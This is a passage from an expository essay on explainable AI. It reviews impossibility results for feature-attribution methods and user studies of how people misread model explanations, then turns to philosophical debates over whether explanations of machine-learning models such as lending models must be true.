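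The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might fail less often on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case for a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a bell curve. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the attribution at x = 1 had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

They then ran experiments on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and took 20 test examples. They used the attributions to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. They checked these predictions by running the networks on copies of each example with that input moved up and down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients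 came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was near chance. These were small networks and standard datasets, so the results don't show how often attributions fail elsewhere, but they suggest that the theorem matters in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of cases where a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, without false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than a known rate. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. A few runs with a higher income are enough to tell an applicant how a pay rise would affect the output, and the answer is a counterfactual explanation.

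### The methods in 2025 and 2026

The methods remain in use despite these results. In 2025, Martens and colleagues still list feature importance, saliency maps and counterfactuals among the popular approaches, and warn about how they can go wrong. An explanation may include job stability when the model doesn't use it. Running SHAP twice with different random seeds may give different sets of important inputs for the same refusal.

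*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends these methods for scientific work that tests their suggestions independently. It first collects the criticisms, including Cynthia Rudin's objection that such explanations only approximate the model. The criticisms also include mathematical results from 2024 and 2025 that, according to Oh, show that finding explanations which are both interpretable and true to the model's predictions is typically NP-hard or worse. A given model may still have a short exact explanation, like the rule about jobs and guarantors, but there may be no quick way to find it.

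*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are strongly correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. Suppose income and rent rise and fall together, and a bank can train two equally accurate models, one relying mainly on income and the other mainly on rent. A faithful ranking puts income first for the first model and rent first for the second. A stable ranking has to be the same whichever model the bank happened to train, so it can't be faithful to both. The core proof takes four lines, and the program Lean has checked it.

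A bank that only needs to explain one refusal by one fixed model can give up stability and rank the inputs as that model uses them. The theorem matters more to a researcher who wants to learn from the ranking whether income or rent better predicts default, because retraining the model could reverse the answer. The researcher can avoid false precision by leaving the two unranked.

Even an accurate attribution may be the wrong explanation to give. Martens and colleagues describe a rejected applicant who receives a SHAP list of the 100 most important inputs, when an extra $200 of income would have got the application approved.

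## What people take from explanations of outputs, 2018 to 2026

Whether a loan applicant can use a list of SHAP values depends on the applicant as well as the list, so researchers have tested explanations on people. In these tests, people often felt they understood a model better after reading an explanation, but their predictions and decisions improved much less and sometimes got worse.

### How researchers measure grasp

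Consider a model that predicts what apartments on New York's Upper West Side sell for:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used this formula in experiments with laypeople. An experimenter can test in several ways whether someone grasps it:

- In forward simulation, the person predicts the model's output for a given input. For one bathroom and 788 square feet, the right answer is $878,000.
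- In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts the output for a changed input. A second bathroom would raise it by $350,000.
- In error detection, the person says when the model is wrong, or corrects it. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the formula gives $1,516,000, which is far too high.

All of these test whether people can use an explanation to do something. In many studies, people instead rate how satisfied they are with an explanation, how much they trust the model or how well they understand it. These ratings are quick to collect, but they measure only how people feel, including the sense of understanding that Hempel and Trout distrusted.

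Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, proposes judging an explanation by how well it enables its audience to answer what-if questions. The explanation must also be reasonably accurate, and the questions must vary enough that nobody passes by luck. Kim argues that winning trust is not enough, since developers could get doctors to trust a program's diagnoses by hypnotising them.

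The results of a test of what people learn from an explanation depend on where the correct answers come from. In one of Kim's examples, a program labels a photograph as a cardinal and explains that the bird lacks the black wings of a scarlet tanager. The experimenter asks what would happen if the bird had black wings. Kim counts only "less likely to be a cardinal" as correct, although the explanation supports "more likely to be a scarlet tanager" just as well. Someone has to run the program on an altered photograph to find out how its output would change. If the experimenter takes the correct answers from the explanation instead, everyone who has learned a false explanation well will pass.

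Forward simulation has a different weakness, because people can often guess a model's output from what they know about the world. Suppose a program sorts beer reviews into positive and negative and is right 84% of the time, while a person is right 87%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the person can predict the program's output for about 75% of the reviews by judging each review and assuming the program will agree. A simulation score therefore means little without a comparison group that saw no explanation.

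### A visible formula and an apartment with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices. Four groups had a model with either two or eight inputs and with its formula either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. The groups with a model saw practically the same predictions for the same apartments, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, they guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve more, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

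People who could see the two-input formula did best at forward simulation. Those who could see the eight-input formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in their second experiment. Every number in the longer formula was true of the model, but eight inputs were already too many for people to use in a quick task, and Räz's complete history of a refusal would be far longer.

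The last apartment had three bathrooms and only one bedroom. People who could see either formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't, so they were worse at correcting the mistake. The reported test statistics imply a small effect, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and about a third of one in the second, which repeated the first with lower prices. Most people would expect the opposite, that a visible formula makes errors easier to catch.

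In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. They also thought that people who had just worked out the model's high price might have been influenced by it when making their own estimates, so they dropped the simulation task from the fourth experiment. The difference returned among the 800 new participants, with those who could see the formula correcting the model less. It essentially vanished when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Since nobody in this experiment had to simulate the model first, this supports the explanation that the formula distracted people.

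The people with the two-input formula correctly grasped how the model computes a price. But to notice that the price was absurd, they also had to consider what a third bathroom is worth in a one-bedroom apartment, which they couldn't learn from the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed the strange apartments accordingly. A visible formula can thus help someone who has time to look for the model's weak points, even if it hinders someone trying to price twelve apartments for a flat fee of $2.50.

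### Data scientists and the income of 38-year-olds

Professionals also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had trained it on 1994 American census data into which they had deliberately introduced errors. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average, so the model's predictions jumped at age 38.

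Some participants had SHAP plots, and others had plots of a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM computes a separate curve for each input and adds the results, so anyone can look at the curves directly. Only four of the 11 participants found anything suspicious about age. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant who saw the jump at 38 on a GAM plot commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

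The plot was completely faithful here, because a GAM's curve is part of the model. The model did treat 38-year-olds differently, but the participant took this fact about the model for a fact about people's incomes, which is the mistake Oh and Jin warn against.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half of them saw manipulated plots, with the input names swapped so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They answered questions about the plots as accurately as the participants who saw accurate plots. That isn't surprising, since a typical question asked which input ranked third in the plot. More worryingly, the two groups considered the explanations equally reasonable.

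The manipulation did lead participants to express less confidence in the model, but few mentioned any suspicions, and about two thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying it. Many wrote that the numbers looked good, or invented a story to fit the plot. One participant who saw manipulated SHAP plots thought that the high income of a married, college-educated person "makes actual sense".

The kind of explanation also mattered. People read the GAM plots more accurately than the SHAP plots and found the task less demanding. The two tools explained different models, which may account for some of the difference, although both models were about 90% accurate.

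*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) compared machine-learning practitioners who had interpretability tools with others who did not. Those with the tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The 119 participants worked with machine learning for a living, so lack of training is an unlikely explanation. The paper attributes the result to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. A clear plot may therefore lead people to stop looking too soon.

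Experience may help a little. In the 2020 survey, more experienced data scientists were less likely to accept the manipulated plots. For *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues watched and interviewed 23 data scientists. They describe novices as driven by curiosity and experts by efficiency and caution. Such interviews can show how experts work, but not how many errors their caution prevents.

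### Feeling of understanding before and after a test

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tested whether SHAP values produce the illusion of explanatory depth that Rozenblit and Keil had found with zippers and can openers. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether borrowers would default. Participants saw tables of 16 loan requests, with red shading on the entries that raised the predicted risk and blue on those that lowered it. Participants could also invent a borrower and see the model's prediction.

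Chromik and colleagues ran the study once with a moderator present and once online. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points:

| Rating given after | With a moderator (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
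| taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions, most of them forward simulation. For example, a participant might see a new borrower and be asked whether the model predicted a risk of 0 to 20%, 21 to 40%, and so on. The online participants got 2.66 questions right on average, when guessing would have produced 1.86, which is only about 13% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The participants with a moderator averaged slightly more, 2.85, after spending more than twice as long as the online participants exploring the SHAP values.

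The online participants ended up less sure that they understood the model than before they saw any explanation. Writing an explanation significantly lowered people's ratings of their own understanding only when a moderator was present. Answering the test questions didn't lower the ratings in either group, so people apparently didn't notice how badly they were doing until they saw their scores.

The study has two weaknesses. Its scale defined a rating of 4 as understanding the relative importance of the inputs. Someone can know that a bad credit record matters more than marital status without being able to predict a borrower's risk to within 20 percentage points, so some of the people who rated themselves at 4 or 5 may have been right. Also, everyone saw SHAP values before taking the test, so the low scores don't show whether the values helped. The study does show that people's ratings went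 up after they saw explanations, even though most of them couldn't predict the model's outputs.

### Accepting advice, right or wrong

People usually receive an explanation together with a recommendation and have to decide whether to follow the recommendation. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied this with 1,626 online participants, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. They received advice from a program that used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far weaker than current ones. The program was about as accurate as the participants, scoring 84% on the reviews and 65% on the law school questions.

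Some participants saw only the program's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words that LIME had picked or a phrase that one of the researchers had chosen. For the law school questions, it was a short argument based on a preparation book. Participants earned a bonus for getting more than 90% of the reviews right, which they couldn't do by always following the program.

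For the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the program's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the program alone. When they also saw highlights supporting the program's answer, they were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations in the other two tasks either.

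Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the program's advice was right, and less accurate on beer reviews and law school questions when it was wrong. The researchers found this pattern in a further analysis rather than by testing one of their original hypotheses, but they had also seen it in their pilot study.

People can become over-reliant on a program's advice with little change in their overall accuracy. Suppose, hypothetically, that explanations lead people to accept correct advice 2 percentage points more often and wrong advice 10 points more often. If the program is right 84% of the time, the first change adds about 1.7 points to their accuracy and the second removes 1.6. Their overall accuracy hardly changes, although they have become much worse at catching mistakes.

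Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the program's confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence advice less often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. Once they doubted the program's answer, they still had to find the right one themselves.

For beer reviews with this mixed kind of highlighting, 53% of participants found the explanations useful when a researcher had chosen the phrases, compared with 38% when LIME had. For book reviews, the figures were 50% and 40%. The explanations that more people found useful did not make participants significantly more accurate in either task.

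Fluent explanations from language models add to the problem. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read a model's explanation of its answer and judge how likely the answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. The gap between people's estimates and the models' actual accuracy narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the probability the model assigned to its answer. Newer models may be right more often than those in the study, but length would still be a poor reason to believe them.

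### Where explanations helped

Many experiments had found that people made better decisions with explanations. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all of these experiments, the program was much more accurate than the people. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the program's predictions and explanations, while the program alone was right 87.0% of the time. When a program is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their results, whether or not they understand it, so this kind of gain isn't evidence of grasp.

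On book reviews that the program got wrong, most of which people working alone had found easy, explanations raised people's accuracy by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants, who learned the correct answer after each review, saw the program make obvious mistakes and came to rely on it less. They also cite a medical GAM that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with a history of asthma. Medical experts saw this in the explanation and suspected that the model had learned a misleading correlation.

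In both cases, people could compare the model with something they already knew, and had reason to. The red message about the apartment had a similar effect, although it described the input and not the model. Martens and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a doctor follows flawed advice because the explanation happens to match what the doctor already believes. An explanation that fits a person's expectations is easy to grasp but gives them little reason to check anything.

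These results suggest showing people the case before the model's answer, as in the third apartment experiment. Bansal and colleagues also propose giving the advice only after a person has made an initial decision, but note that this would take more time. A lender that uses a model to get through applications quickly may not accept the delay.

### Whether measured grasp is grasp of something true

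In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) propose judging an explanation by the mental model a person forms from it. The explanation succeeds if further observations of the program don't contradict that mental model. They therefore treat faithfulness as useful but not necessary. If contradictions turn up, the person can revise their beliefs and look again, so an explanation may take several rounds of questions. They think society or regulators should decide how long a person must search before stopping.

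This standard still depends partly on truth, because the program's outputs can show that a belief is false. For example, an applicant who misreads the SHAP values for the two-input lending model from the previous section could discover the mistake by running the model without the job.

But people can hold a false belief about how a model works and still predict its outputs. Suppose a model uses only input a, and input b has the same value as a for every applicant. Someone who believes the model uses b instead will get every forward-simulation question about real applicants right. Only a question that changes one input but not the other would expose the mistake. Counterfactual simulation is therefore the stricter test, if the experimenter asks about the right changes and scores people's answers against the model's actual outputs. Even then, it shows only that a person knows how the outputs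 depend on the inputs. Two networks could compute the same function in different ways, and no question about their outputs could distinguish them.

Researchers usually measure graspability with ratings, which don't reliably track whether people have grasped anything true. Chromik's participants felt that they understood more than they could show, and Kaur's found false plots as reasonable as true ones. Questions about what a plot displays test only whether people can read it. Asking people to simulate a model can reveal whether they truly grasp its behaviour, as it did for the two-input apartment formula, but the people who could see that formula were also worse at noticing an absurd price. Finding out whether an explanation will help people catch a model's errors requires testing them on cases where the model is wrong.

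## Philosophers' answers for machine learning, from 2018 onwards

Since about 2018, philosophers have tried to settle how true an explanation has to be in machine learning. Experiments can't settle this, though they can measure how much people grasp. Some philosophers no longer require explanations to be true. Others still do and treat making an explanation understandable as a separate task, or compare simplified accounts of a model with the idealizations of physics. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would rather avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly.

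### Two proposals from 2018

Two papers from 2018 called for explanations that are both true and graspable, but neither specified how true or graspable they must be. Kim's grasp-ability test uses what-if questions and includes a moderate truth condition, which allows explanations that aren't strictly true, such as telling a young child that humans descended from apes.

In one of Kim's examples, a bank's program rejects a black applicant's mortgage application. The bank submits ten fake applications with equal qualifications, and the program accepts all five from white applicants but only two of the five from black applicants. After investigating further, the bank tells the original applicant that the program had linked African American names to zip codes with high poverty rates, and poverty to repayment. Kim counts this explanation as good only if the applicant can say that a whiter-sounding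 name would have made approval more likely.

But the applicant could work that out from the ten fake applications alone, even if the story about zip codes were wrong. So a correct what-if answer doesn't show that an explanation meets the truth condition, and somebody has to check the explanation's accuracy separately.

In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations in Automated Decision-Making*, Tarek Besold and Sara Uckelman argued that whether something counts as an explanation depends on the people involved and their context. They wanted explanations to be sufficiently true and epistemically satisfying, which roughly means that they meet the recipient's need to know. If satisfaction is only a feeling, a false reason can produce it as easily as a true one. Their proposal then depends on how much truth is sufficient, a question later philosophers disagree about.

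### Understanding without true explanations

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez proposed that researchers aim for understanding instead of explanation. He argued that scientific explanations have to be true, and that researchers can't give true explanations of opaque models. But he agreed with Elgin that falsehoods can help people understand things, so people can still understand a model by studying a surrogate. He compared surrogates to subway maps, which distort the distances between stations but have to show the right lines and intersections.

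Páez accepted only some falsehoods. He wanted surrogates to be as faithful as possible to the original model, and their makers to be completely open about where they fail. The intended users must also be able to understand the surrogates. He noted that none of the methods in a large survey came with real experiments on how long people need to understand a surrogate.

He also denied that understanding why one thing happened requires truth. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed, although the theory is strictly false. The error is tiny, however. At 30 metres per second, Newton's and Einstein's formulas for the energy of a falling beam differ by less than one part in a hundred trillion. By contrast, the additive formula for the lending model with two inputs was wrong by 0.125 for every applicant. The bridge example shows that someone can understand an event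 despite very small errors, which Kvanvig and other moderate factivists could accept.

Páez's case for dropping truth therefore depends on his claim that nobody can give a true explanation of what an opaque model did. He based this claim on randomness and a lack of access.

Developers do use randomness when they select data and train a network. That randomness affects which network they end up with, but the network that refused the applicant has fixed parameters. Suppose a tiny network has one input x and two hidden units. One unit computes max(0, 2x − 1) and the other computes max(0, x − 3), where "max" means that negative results become zero. The output is three times the first unit plus five times the second. For x = 4, the units give 7 and 1, so the output is 3 × 7 + 5 × 1 = 26. A different random start might have led to different parameters, but this network will output 26 every time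 someone enters 4.

Some systems also draw random numbers when they produce an output, as language models often do. A developer who records those numbers can still repeat the run, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware.

In a later book chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez accepts that a trained model "does not behave stochastically", which undercuts his earlier premise about randomness. Elsewhere in the chapter, he still argues that inputs don't determine outputs in a lawlike way, partly because no class of inputs always leads to the correct decision. But an output can be predictable without being correct, as when a classifier labels the same husky a wolf every time.

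Páez claims that nobody can verify the parameters in a network's hidden layers. He appeals to the identifiability problem, which is that many different parameter settings can fit the training data equally well. In the tiny network, for example, if we swap the two hidden units, along with the 3 and the 5, every output stays the same, so nobody could tell from the outputs which version was running.

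But the bank has a file that contains the parameters, so it doesn't have to infer them from the outputs. Páez places the true description of the model in what Karl Popper called World 3, the realm of abstract things such as theories, and says that people can never reach it. Yet the bank's engineers load that description whenever they run the model. Applicants and outside researchers may well lack access, but only because the bank keeps the file secret.

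Páez argues more convincingly that even people who saw all the parameters couldn't relate them to the applicant's entries, because the effect of each entry depends on the others. He gives good reasons to think that people can't grasp the true account of a large network, but not that no true account exists.

### Success in place of truth

In his later chapter, Páez measures people's understanding of a model by what they can successfully do with it, such as say what would have happened in other cases, fix the system, profit from it or game it. Context determines which of these abilities matter, so a doctor and a developer can need different surrogates for the same model.

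Some of the philosophers Páez draws on, including Ylikoski, still require the answers to what-if questions to be correct. Páez doubts that this is reasonable, because many such answers are impossible to check. We may be unable to check what the climate would be like if nobody had ever burned coal, but anyone with access to a trained network can change an input and run it again. This makes it unusually easy to require true answers in machine learning, where lack of evidence is a poor reason to give up on truth.

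A person who reliably gets correct answers about the original model by using a false surrogate learns something true from it. Hubert and Malfatti describe scientists who extract truths from false theories in a similar way. Judging people by their success therefore still requires their conclusions to be true, though it relaxes that requirement for what they read.

Páez prefers surrogates for the whole model to counterfactual explanations of single outputs. He argues that people can learn from a counterfactual how to change the output, but not why it changes. He cites an experiment in which van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could identify the decisive factor behind a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. Participants who saw only counterfactuals did no better at either task than participants who saw no explanation. Those who saw rules did better at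 identifying the decisive factor but not at predicting the advice.

This is evidence against relying on counterfactuals alone, but it also weakens the case for rules, because Páez judges understanding partly by whether people can predict what a system will do in new situations. More evidence would help, since only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included user studies, according to a survey by Keane and colleagues that Páez cites.

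### Separating explanation from interpretation

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher take almost the opposite view in *What is Interpretability?* (2021). They hold that scientists can explain neural networks with the same theories of explanation they use for everything else, and that a complex explanation is still an explanation. If a conclusion follows from a single law, it also follows from a hundred laws that together imply that law, though the longer deduction is harder to understand.

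Their main example is a network that classifies images. The explanation of one classification lists all the weights and connections, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. This explanation is much like the enormous calculation for the bank's network that satisfied Hempel and Oppenheim's four conditions.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher distinguish giving such an explanation from interpreting it, which means producing a more understandable explanation from it. An interpretation can cover the whole model or a single output, and it can match the original explanation exactly or only approximate it.

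This neatly describes what a bank does when it turns a calculation into a letter. But it doesn't resolve the conflict between truth and graspability, because an exact interpretation may be too long to follow and an approximate one may be false. The disagreement with Räz, who denies that a complete history of a refusal would be an explanation at all, is therefore partly about what "explanation" means. Räz's usage is safer for applicants, because under the other one a bank could send an applicant a disk full of weights and claim that it had explained the refusal and only left out the interpretation. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected much the same argument when it held that handing over an algorithm is not enough.

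Páez replies that the thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown, because every output then has one. If an explanation is instead a text that truthfully describes what produced the output, he denies that one is always available. He argues that nobody can verify the weights, so his denial fails for any network whose owner has the file containing them.

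His other objection is better. Hempel required laws to be general, but Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher treat the weights as lawlike premises, and a list of weights describes one particular piece of software. Their example therefore doesn't fit Hempel's theory as it stands, though it might be repaired by treating the weights as circumstances instead. In the thermometer example, the circumstances included the instrument being a glass tube containing mercury, and the laws were about glass and mercury in general. Here, the law could be that hardware of this kind carries out arithmetic correctly.

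Even a successful repair wouldn't achieve much. Páez himself notes that philosophers now regard Hempel's models as being of mainly historical interest, and Räz adds that fitting the deductive form doesn't make something a good explanation.

Páez also objects to the other theories that Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher apply. When they use Hempel's theory of statistical explanation, they explain the network's accuracy rate instead of a single output. An applicant who asked about one refusal would learn only why the model is usually right. When they use causal theories, they speak of signals passing between artificial neurons, which Páez considers only an analogy because a network is a mathematical object. He grants that real causes operate in the computer running it, but thinks nobody could match them to the mathematical steps. That last claim goes too far, since computers are useful only because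 engineers make electrical states correspond reliably to numbers.

He finds it odd that they pass over what-if theories like Woodward's as too dependent on the audience. But these theories seem to suit neural networks best, because anyone who can run a network can make the changes the theories describe.

### Surrogates as idealizations

Many critics of LIME and similar methods say that these methods rationalize a model's output instead of explaining it. Babic and colleagues (2021) warned that people who read the results get only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs their objection in three steps:

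1. A surrogate doesn't compute the same function as the original model.
2. A surrogate represents the original model imperfectly.
3. If both of these are true, the surrogate probably doesn't give people a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. The ideal gas law also misdescribes how gases work and makes imperfect predictions, but students who learn it understand gases better than before. He argues that LIME's distortions have three features of good idealizations.

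The distortions make the account simpler, since a person could work through a linear formula with pen and paper. They also mark what doesn't matter. LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that it treats as unimportant, much as the gas law's assumption of zero forces between molecules, on Strevens's reading, marks those forces as making no difference.

Finally, the distortions help people focus on one pattern among many. Fleisher takes an example from Potochnik. Vampire bats that find no blood at night receive regurgitated blood from other bats. Biologists explain this sharing with a repeated game between two bats, and assume that the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are far from true, and population size and sexual reproduction do affect how bats evolve. Ignoring these factors helps biologists see how sharing benefits bats in the long run. LIME similarly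 ignores large changes to an application, because applicants are more likely to be able to make small ones.

The comparison is weakest for flagging. A physicist knows that real molecules attract one another, so setting that attraction to zero is obviously false and works as a signal. Someone looking at a greyed-out patch can't tell whether it made no difference or narrowly missed inclusion in a list of ten.

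Fleisher counts these features as evidence only when the surrogate also predicts well and meets the other usual standards for scientific models, since it's easy to invent a simple and completely false model. He admits that different methods often disagree about the same output, and that successful uses may be relatively rare at present. He shows that a false surrogate can help people understand a model, but a bank would still have to show that its own surrogate does.

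Fleisher also considers how anyone can know that a surrogate is right about a model that nobody fully understands. He answers that scientists are in the same position with bats and the climate, which they know only through imperfect models. The bank is in a much better position than biologists studying vampire bats, because it can run its network thousands of times before it sends a letter, while they can't rerun the bats' evolution. It therefore has less excuse for leaving an idealization unchecked.

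Truth also matters more when the applicant wants to know whether the refusal was justified. Fleisher says that a bank fails to respect the applicant's right to an explanation if it blames a low income for a decision that was based on something else. A surrogate may be good enough for a developer looking for faults but not for the refusal letter.

### Telling idealization from deception

Emily Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024) examines when a distortion is acceptable. The title stands for successful idealizations and deceptive explanations. Like Fleisher, she thinks falsehood alone isn't the problem, since scientists have always used deliberate distortions. She therefore wants researchers to examine each method's distortions and limitations, and to ask whether these can be part of a successful idealization, as they often are in the natural sciences. She finds that leading feature-importance methods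 and counterfactual explanations both currently fall short, and suggests remedies.

The earlier examples illustrate this kind of evaluation. Ignoring the forces between molecules hardly matters for a thin gas, and physicists know when it starts to matter. But the additive formula for the lending model leaves out the interaction between having a job and having a guarantor, which is what an applicant needs to know about.

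Counterfactual explanations can also fail, even when they are exactly true, partly because many of the methods that produce them treat the inputs as causally independent, as Páez points out. The applicant with 37 points could truthfully be told that an extra 26,000 of income would bring the total to the required 50. Suppose the applicant follows this advice by taking a better-paid job in another city. The applicant gains 13 points for income but loses the 12 points for four years at the same address, and is refused again with a total of 38. The explanation was true of the model only with every other input unchanged.

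### Putting an explanation to the test

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that explanations based on these methods should make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. They are mainly interested in scientists who use a model to learn about the world, but the same requirement makes sense for explanations of the model itself.

Their opening example is scurvy. In the 18th century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured sailors of it, and the British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797. The remedy then kept failing for more than a century because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. These failures made sense only after researchers identified vitamin C in the 1930s. "Lemons cure scurvy" had fitted the early evidence, but people couldn't tell from it which lemon juice would work.

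To compare rival explanations, Boge and Mosig use a measure of explanatory power from Schupbach and Sprenger. For a hypothesis H and a new piece of evidence e, it is

power = [P(H | e) − P(H | not e)] / [P(H | e) + P(H | not e)]

P(H | e) is the probability of H if the evidence turns up, and P(H | not e) is its probability if the evidence doesn't. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the evidence has no bearing on the hypothesis.

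Fleisher mentions a classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies that, according to LIME, relied on snow in the background. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that the classifier relies on the snow or on the animal, and we paste one of the wolves onto a picture of grass. With invented numbers, the label should change to "husky" with a probability of 95% if the classifier relies on the snow and 5% if it relies on the animal. If the label changes, the probability of the snow hypothesis rises from 50% to 95%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 5%. The power is (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9.

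If we instead show the classifier another wolf in the snow, both hypotheses predict the label "wolf" equally strongly. The probability of the snow hypothesis stays at 50% whatever label the classifier gives, so the power is 0, and it would still be 0 with thousands of similar photographs. Boge and Mosig similarly criticise the ordinary machine-learning practice of testing a model only on data the developers already have. They favour a framework by Schuhmacher and colleagues in which researchers combine a heatmap or similar output with background knowledge, form a hypothesis and then run new experiments to test it.

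Researchers can sometimes find out what information a network uses without following its calculations. When particle physicists statistically removed information about certain physical quantities from a network's data, its performance collapsed. They could conclude that the network had relied on this information, although they had learned nothing about how the network stored or processed it.

A bank should at least check that a plausible summary survives a few tests designed to prove it wrong. These tests can expose a false reason, but a summary that passes them may still be incomplete.

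### Replacing the opaque model

Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. In a passage that Páez quotes, she says that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the model.

This is a strong argument against surrogates for a whole model, but it doesn't cover every explanation. In the tiny network above, the output for any x above 3 is exactly 11x − 18. Someone who entered 4 can learn that each additional unit would raise the output by 11, which is completely true. The formula doesn't describe the whole network, because for x = 2 it gives 4 and the network gives 9. Many real networks consist of steps like these, and near almost any input they follow an exact linear formula, though perhaps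 only for very small changes. Rudin's argument doesn't apply to a true counterfactual statement either, because it too describes only a small part of what the model does.

One of Páez's examples supports Rudin's recommendation better than it supports his. To show how useful surrogates are, he describes a short list of if-then rules for predicting strokes, which Letham, Rudin and colleagues published in 2015. The rules are about as complex as the scoring systems doctors already use. But the developers trained the list directly on data, not to imitate another model, so a doctor who reads it is reading the model itself. They found that it performed about as well as one opaque type of model and not much worse than another.

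Räz agrees that developers should prefer interpretable models when these perform similarly, and says that recent results suggest they do for tabular data, such as a bank's records on borrowers. Where they perform worse, he sees a different loss of truth, because the model captures the world less well. Suppose an opaque model is right about 90 of 100 applicants and a readable one about 88, and a surrogate agrees with the opaque model on 95. The readable model allows a true explanation for every applicant, but the bank misjudges two more people. If the bank uses the opaque model instead, the surrogate gets the decision itself wrong for five. Which is worse depends on how much harm a mistaken loan decision does compared with a false explanation. Fleisher notes that many developers see a real accuracy advantage for neural networks in tasks such as image recognition and translation, where replacing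 them would be expensive.

### Why simplicity has no single measure

Following Rudin's advice also requires knowing which models people can read. Páez quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's warning that a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A numerical measure of simplicity would let a regulator set a limit.

In *ML interpretability: Simple isn't easy*, Räz examined what makes models readable. He concluded that people can grasp a whole function if it is simple, but that simplicity takes different forms. Linear models and decision trees, for example, are both easy to read, but for different reasons. Räz later wrote that simplicity "has no formal characterization".

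Two invented lending rules show how measures of simplicity can conflict. Under one rule, a bank checks for ten warning signs and refuses anyone with at least five. This rule takes one line to write as a points system. It can also be written as a decision tree, which asks about one sign at a time and branches after each answer, but the tree needs 462 end points, whatever order the questions come in.

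Under the other rule, an applicant with a job needs a guarantor, and an applicant without a job needs to own a house. As a decision tree, this has only four end points. But no points system can reproduce it, as four applicants show:

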